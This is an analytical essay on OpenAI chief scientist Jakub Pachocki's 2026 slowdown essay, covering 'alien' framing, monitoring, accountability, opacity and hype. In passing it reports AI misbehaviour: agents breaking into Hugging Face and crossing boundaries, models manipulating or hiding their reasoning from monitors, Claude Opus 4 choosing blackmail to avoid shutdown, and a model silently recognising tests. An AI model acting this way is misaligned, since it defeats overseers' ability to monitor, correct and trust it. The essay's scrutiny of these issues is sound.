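On 6 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for AI companies to slow down. Most people who had called AI alien before then did not build it, but Pachocki directs research at a company that does. His essay is therefore a good test of whether the word "alien" hides the company that makes the AI.

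Pachocki uses "alien" only twice, in the title and near the end, where he hopes people will not be left behind by progress "brought about by an alien intellect exceeding our own". The rest of the essay is about training, monitoring and rules. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote in Fortune that Pachocki sees AI as akin to "an alien lifeform", but Pachocki never calls AI alive.

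### Grown more than designed

By "grown more than designed", Pachocki means that a model is mainly the product of one simple step, repeated an enormous number of times. In its most basic form, the step is:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η* ∇*L*(*θ*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

Here *θ*ₜ is all the network's adjustable numbers after *t* steps, *D*ₜ is the training examples used at that step, and *L* is the error on those examples. ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *η* sets how far the numbers move in the opposite direction. Pachocki writes that the resulting system works through abstract concepts and can simulate parts of human behaviour. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully describe what the whole system does.

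*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) ("We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, objects that calling AI "grown" shifts responsibility away from the people who pick the training examples, define the error and decide when training stops. These people don't choose the final values of the model's parameters, but they are still responsible for the model, just as farmers who grow wheat are responsible for the pesticide they spray on it.

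Huxiu also accuses Pachocki of turning a gap in present knowledge into a claim that AI is unknowable in principle. But Pachocki only predicts that a satisfactory theory of how models generalise is unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. The Chinese essay also has a political aim, to persuade China not to let American fears slow its own industry.

### Why Pachocki does not assume human values

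Pachocki claims that nobody can be sure how AI will act in situations unlike its training, a problem he calls generalisation. He does not claim that AI lacks human values. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles when its instructions conflict, when someone tries to mislead it, or when it thinks nobody is watching. Value alignment concerns him more in the long run, because more capable models will face situations further from their training.

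He describes two ways to teach values. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but only if training covers the right kinds of situations. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents didn't manipulate people to achieve their goals, but still did other things that were clearly out of bounds. The other way is to build on pretraining, either by writing examples of good conduct or by steering the model towards the well-behaved characters in its training text. Enough further training on very hard goals can undo this. The model's reasoning may still sound good, but the model may learn to use it to justify whatever achieves the goal.

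Testing gives limited assurance about how a model will behave in use. If a model behaves well in *n* independent tests, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below about 3/*n*, or three in a million after a million tests. But this limit applies only to situations like the tests, and if the model can distinguish tests from real use, even ordinary use may differ from them.

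Pachocki could have made this whole argument without the word "alien". People who behave well under supervision don't always behave well without it, so a careful bank checks its cashiers' work. The word adds a reason to expect unfamiliar kinds of mistakes from AI, which checks like the bank's may not catch.

### What he asks for

Because OpenAI can't predict how its models will generalise, it depends on watching them. Its main tool is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

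Pachocki reports that the tool is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

He therefore hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until the industry has shared "safety bars", standards that a developer must meet before it continues. These would build on companies' own policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but would be mandatory. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority, and promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

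The 2023 pause letter named a model, a length of time and a fallback if companies refused, while Pachocki gives no date or threshold and doesn't explain who at OpenAI would decide that a slowdown was necessary. Starting from the companies' own policies would also let them write the first draft of the rules that bind them. Still, he addresses all his demands to companies or governments, as the letter did.

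### Who acts in the essay

The table compares passages where Pachocki names a choice OpenAI made with passages on the same subject where development seems to happen by itself.

| Subject | OpenAI chooses | It happens by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | From about 2017, OpenAI "sought out access to much more compute" than it had planned. | More computing power drives progress in machine intelligence. |
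| Direction of research | OpenAI puts automated AI research ahead of mathematics. | Self-improvement is "a natural conclusion of sustained technological progress". |
| Monitoring | OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1-preview model from users, mainly to protect it from pressure to supervise it. | The AI is getting better at manipulating its reasoning. |
| The July break-in | Pachocki mentions no choice. | The agents kept to one boundary and crossed others. |
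| The next few years | OpenAI will withhold scaling as needed. | "We are facing a transition" to a world of incredibly intelligent machines. |

Pachocki names OpenAI more often than critics of the word "alien" might expect, but he presents its two largest decisions as necessary. He writes that scaling up was "the only way" for OpenAI to be at the frontier of AI research, and that working towards self-improvement is now "the only way" to remain there. Both decisions may follow from wanting to be at the frontier. But OpenAI chose that goal too, and Pachocki defends it only briefly, as a way to influence what advanced AI does to the world.

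Monitoring also became harder partly because OpenAI trained stronger models and deployed them in settings where they talk to people and use tools. In *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who fears that AI could kill everyone, asks how the models became better at manipulating their reasoning. He lists possible causes that Pachocki leaves out, including changes to the models' architecture and training environments. Like the critics who object to calling AI "alien", he wants to know what the company did.

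The essay is more open to the criticism that it hides people's labour than to the criticism that it hides the company. Pachocki praises reinforcement learning from human feedback as an advance and discusses pretraining data, but he doesn't mention the people who gave the feedback or wrote the data.

### The accountability sink

Three weeks later, Houser (2026) called superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink" in *The Other AIs*, an article for the newsletter The Contrarian. "Accountability sink" is the writer Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that absorbs blame so that no decision-maker is held responsible. Houser combines this point about blame with the distraction argument, and argues that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do on its own, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do with it now.

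Houser describes two ways in which a future AI can excuse what companies do today. One is to argue that the future AI already has power over us, as in Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who did not help create it. This has little to do with Pachocki, who wants people to build AI more slowly. He comes closer to Houser's description when he writes that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular. Whether or not it is, every company can use the argument equally well, and if they all accept it, each becomes part of the danger the others are defending against. Pachocki adds that the argument must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

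The other way is to hint that the future AI has already arrived. Houser thinks OpenAI did this after the July break-in, by presenting its agents as "this mysterious creature we discovered" instead of admitting that it had built a weapon and switched off the safety lock. Pachocki's only passage about the break-in supports this reading. He describes what the agents did and failed to do, but doesn't mention that OpenAI had turned off safeguards, which the company had already admitted.

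An accountability sink also has to deflect blame, and this one has not stopped California from suing OpenAI. The essay could help a plaintiff after a future accident, because Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Houser may still be right about public conversation, since people can stop discussing a subject before a court reaches it.

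### The other post of 6 September

On the same day, OpenAI published figures on how much its research had sped up. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) contrasted the figures with Pachocki's appeal. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) called the figures a boast.

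The figure that drew the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced, but Kahn described the figure as more than three days of "research output". An agent-workday lasts eight hours, so 3.1 of them make 24.8 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. OpenAI cautioned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than one might expect from such figures.

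Less noticed numbers near the end of the post matter more for anyone who wants a slowdown. On 7 August, early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to restrict work on it. Over the following week, the computing power that went to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The amount that went to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. If *A* was the earlier amount for Astra and *B* the amount for the others, then:

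0.172 *B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 *A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9 *A*

fall in the total ≈ (0.15 × 0.592 *A*) / (*A* + 2.9 *A*) ≈ 2.3 per cent

So a company can cut work on its most dangerous model by more than half and still train almost as much overall. The cut may still be worth making if the other models are safer. OpenAI acknowledged the problem, writing that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover where the freed computing power goes. Pachocki's safety bars would also have to cover how that computing power is used.

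Huxiu argues that a company contradicts itself when it says both that it must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, since only the first will happen. But the two positions can be consistent, just as a factory owner can support a pollution limit for the whole industry while polluting as much as competitors do. We can judge whether the owner means it by watching what the owner does when somebody proposes the limit.

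### Is the opacity real?

Pachocki also claims that nobody fully understands these models. Salvaggio (2025) criticised similar claims in *The Black Box Myth*, published in Tech Policy Press more than a year before the essay. Salvaggio accepts that researchers can't trace how a network's numbers combine to produce an answer, but argues that "interpretability is not transparency". A company can publish its training data, its system prompts and its rules for changing a model's output without solving any scientific problem, so keeping them private is a policy decision.

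The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* draws a finer distinction between technical complexity, deliberate secrecy, and a literacy gap, in which the information exists but needs an expert to interpret it. The LessWrong post *When the black box problem becomes the default message* reports the scholar Alondra Nelson's argument that the industry seems to deliberately blur the line between what nobody can know and what companies know but withhold.

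Salvaggio goes too far in one respect. In a test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave the model emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. The prompt left it a choice between blackmail and accepting the shutdown, and it chose blackmail 84 per cent of the time. Salvaggio argues that the model was just following statistical patterns that the prompt had set up. The prompt explains why blackmail was an option, but nothing in the emails explains why the model chose it 84 per cent of the time rather than 5. In *The Black Box Myth*, a Cybernetic Forests newsletter introducing the article, Salvaggio also writes that we know why models write what they do: "it's the data". But the data does not explain what a model learned from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked.

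The people best placed to find out how AI models work are inside the companies that make them. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that not understanding one's own creations was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He hoped for something like a precise MRI scan of a model, and thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand models completely, which had proved difficult, to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

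This is good evidence that the opacity is real. Secrecy can't explain it, because each team can inspect every number in its own company's models. Huxiu recommends the example of Yan Shi, a craftsman in the Chinese classic *Liezi*, who took his lifelike puppet apart to show a king what it was made of. Researchers have done the equivalent with neural networks, but they still can't predict what the whole will do from knowing all the parts. Anthropic, too, may benefit from an air of mystery, but its interpretability team gains little by reporting that its original goal was too ambitious.

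Lindsey's update from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, also supports Pachocki's account of monitoring. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Researchers do know something about what happens inside these models, however. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to translate another's internal state into words and a second to turn the words back into the original numbers. Training reduces the difference between the original numbers and the reconstruction, so the words have to carry a good deal of information about the internal state. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a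 test without mentioning this in its output. The words can still mislead, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true description. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

A company can still keep full records of who trained a model, on what and why. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled explanation of how it works, but its manufacturers still have to document what goes into each batch. OpenAI could record who approved a training run, what the AI graders rewarded and who switched off a safeguard, and let an auditor read the records. Salvaggio is right to ask for such disclosure, but it would not answer Pachocki's question, because an auditor can't know from even a perfect record of a model's training how the model will behave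 in new situations.

### Holding OpenAI to its words

Mowshowitz calls the essay probably the best account of the situation written from inside a major lab. But he thinks "talk is cheap", and wants OpenAI to turn its promise to slow or stop into hard commitments under laws such as SB 53, a 2025 California act on the safety of the most advanced models.

He emphasizes Pachocki's remark that OpenAI could improve its models' mathematics but puts self-improvement first. He argues that this shows companies can steer what AI becomes good at. He would like AI to be worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or, preferably, medical research, and he notes that OpenAI is not trying to steer away from self-improvement. Critics of autonomy language could use the same remark against anyone who calls self-improvement a "natural conclusion".

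Mowshowitz also considers Pachocki's plan to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment the worst possible approach. Huxiu asks how OpenAI could understand such a researcher when it admits that it can't reliably monitor the models it already has. Pachocki proposes keeping people involved and gradually building evidence for safety, and he admits that no lab has solved the problem yet.

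OpenAI's advertising is less modest. Two days after the essay, Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), published on OpenAI's site, repeated the company's claim that GPT-6 Astra is the world's most aligned model. That can be true even if no model is aligned well enough, but a customer who read only Friar's post would not learn of that possibility. Mowshowitz had already complained that Pachocki's wording, "significantly better aligned", was too vague, and suggested giving a measured reduction in bad behaviour instead.

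### Sincere, true and good for business

The charge of hype combines three claims: that the danger is exaggerated, that the speaker doesn't believe in it, and that the company profits from the warning. Critics often show that the company profits and infer the other two.

Pachocki's essay could help OpenAI's business. He writes that AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, that there is only "a narrow window" to secure critical systems with the best models, and that defence will be a main focus of what OpenAI deploys. A head of security who believes him has a good reason to buy from OpenAI. But Pachocki may believe all of it too, and a warning can be honest and correct even if it helps sell a product. To test whether OpenAI means what Pachocki wrote, critics need evidence that would look different if it didn't.

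OpenAI's plans to sell shares could help show whether Pachocki's warning is sincere. Houser suggests that a slowdown could give certain companies more time to raise their revenue before going public, and links to news stories about OpenAI's missed revenue targets and delayed share offering. But a company worried about safety would also delay, so the delay fits both explanations. A prospectus would be better evidence, because American law punishes companies that mislead investors about serious risks. If OpenAI assured investors that it had alignment under control, Pachocki's warning would look like publicity. If the prospectus repeated the warning, that would be weaker evidence of sincerity, since lawyers routinely list remote dangers to protect the company.

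OpenAI's lobbying is a better test. Pachocki supports mandatory safety bars, and OpenAI wrote in its post on research speed that the law should require companies to report publicly on their progress towards self-improvement. Neither mentioned a particular bill, although Congress had a bipartisan safety bill to consider, which Houser described as stalled in late September. The charge would be much stronger if OpenAI praised regulation in general while working against the bills that might pass. Support for a bill would weaken the charge, though less if the rules mainly burdened smaller competitors. Huxiu suspects that audits and mandatory standards would burden them in this way, by turning the leading companies' position into law.

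The industry has so far accepted mostly voluntary measures. According to a Deadline report cited in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), technology leaders signed a "morally binding" pact on 29 September to regulate themselves. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Pachocki had asked for auditors, but as a way to enforce mandatory rules.

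*Managing frontier AI risk*, a November post by OpenAI, says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests. A company interested only in publicity would not need to delay a flagship product, so both decisions are some evidence against the charge, though not much. The pause followed an incident, whereas Pachocki wants companies to slow down before one. A model that deceives people and strays outside its task would have been hard to sell anyway, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

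Warnings from people with nothing to sell are the best evidence that the fear is not just marketing. Mowshowitz quotes Seth Lazar, who writes about AI and power and was once a prominent sceptic. Shortly before Pachocki's essay, Lazar wrote that events since GPT-4 had proved that people who feared losing control of AI were right and sceptics like Lazar were wrong, though Lazar still doubts that AI will cause human extinction. Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay, & Asimov's Three Laws*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was leaving the industry because he feared that nobody would be able to control self-improving AI. Neither warning proves that the danger is real, but both people acted against their own interests, since Lazar had a reputation as a sceptic to protect and Coxon had a job to keep.

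### An official name

Governments can also use language to promote AI. President Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, described it as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

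AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than the best human minds. Under the order, a program that sorts a department's mail would also count as "super intelligence." Bender had complained that "AI" makes many separate products sound like one thing, and the new name also makes them all sound superhuman. It makes Pachocki's warning harder to state clearly too, because a federal report would now have to use "super intelligence" for AI in general and "superintelligent" for what it might one day become.

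The order also drops the word "artificial", the only part of the old name that implied a maker. Harari wanted to drop it too, but because he thought it made people feel too safe. Unlike "super", which sounds like praise, "alien" at least suggests caution.

So far the change affects vocabulary more than law. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain in place for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition. An agency that buys a chatbot may have to call it "SI" on its website, but the contract must still name the company that sold it.
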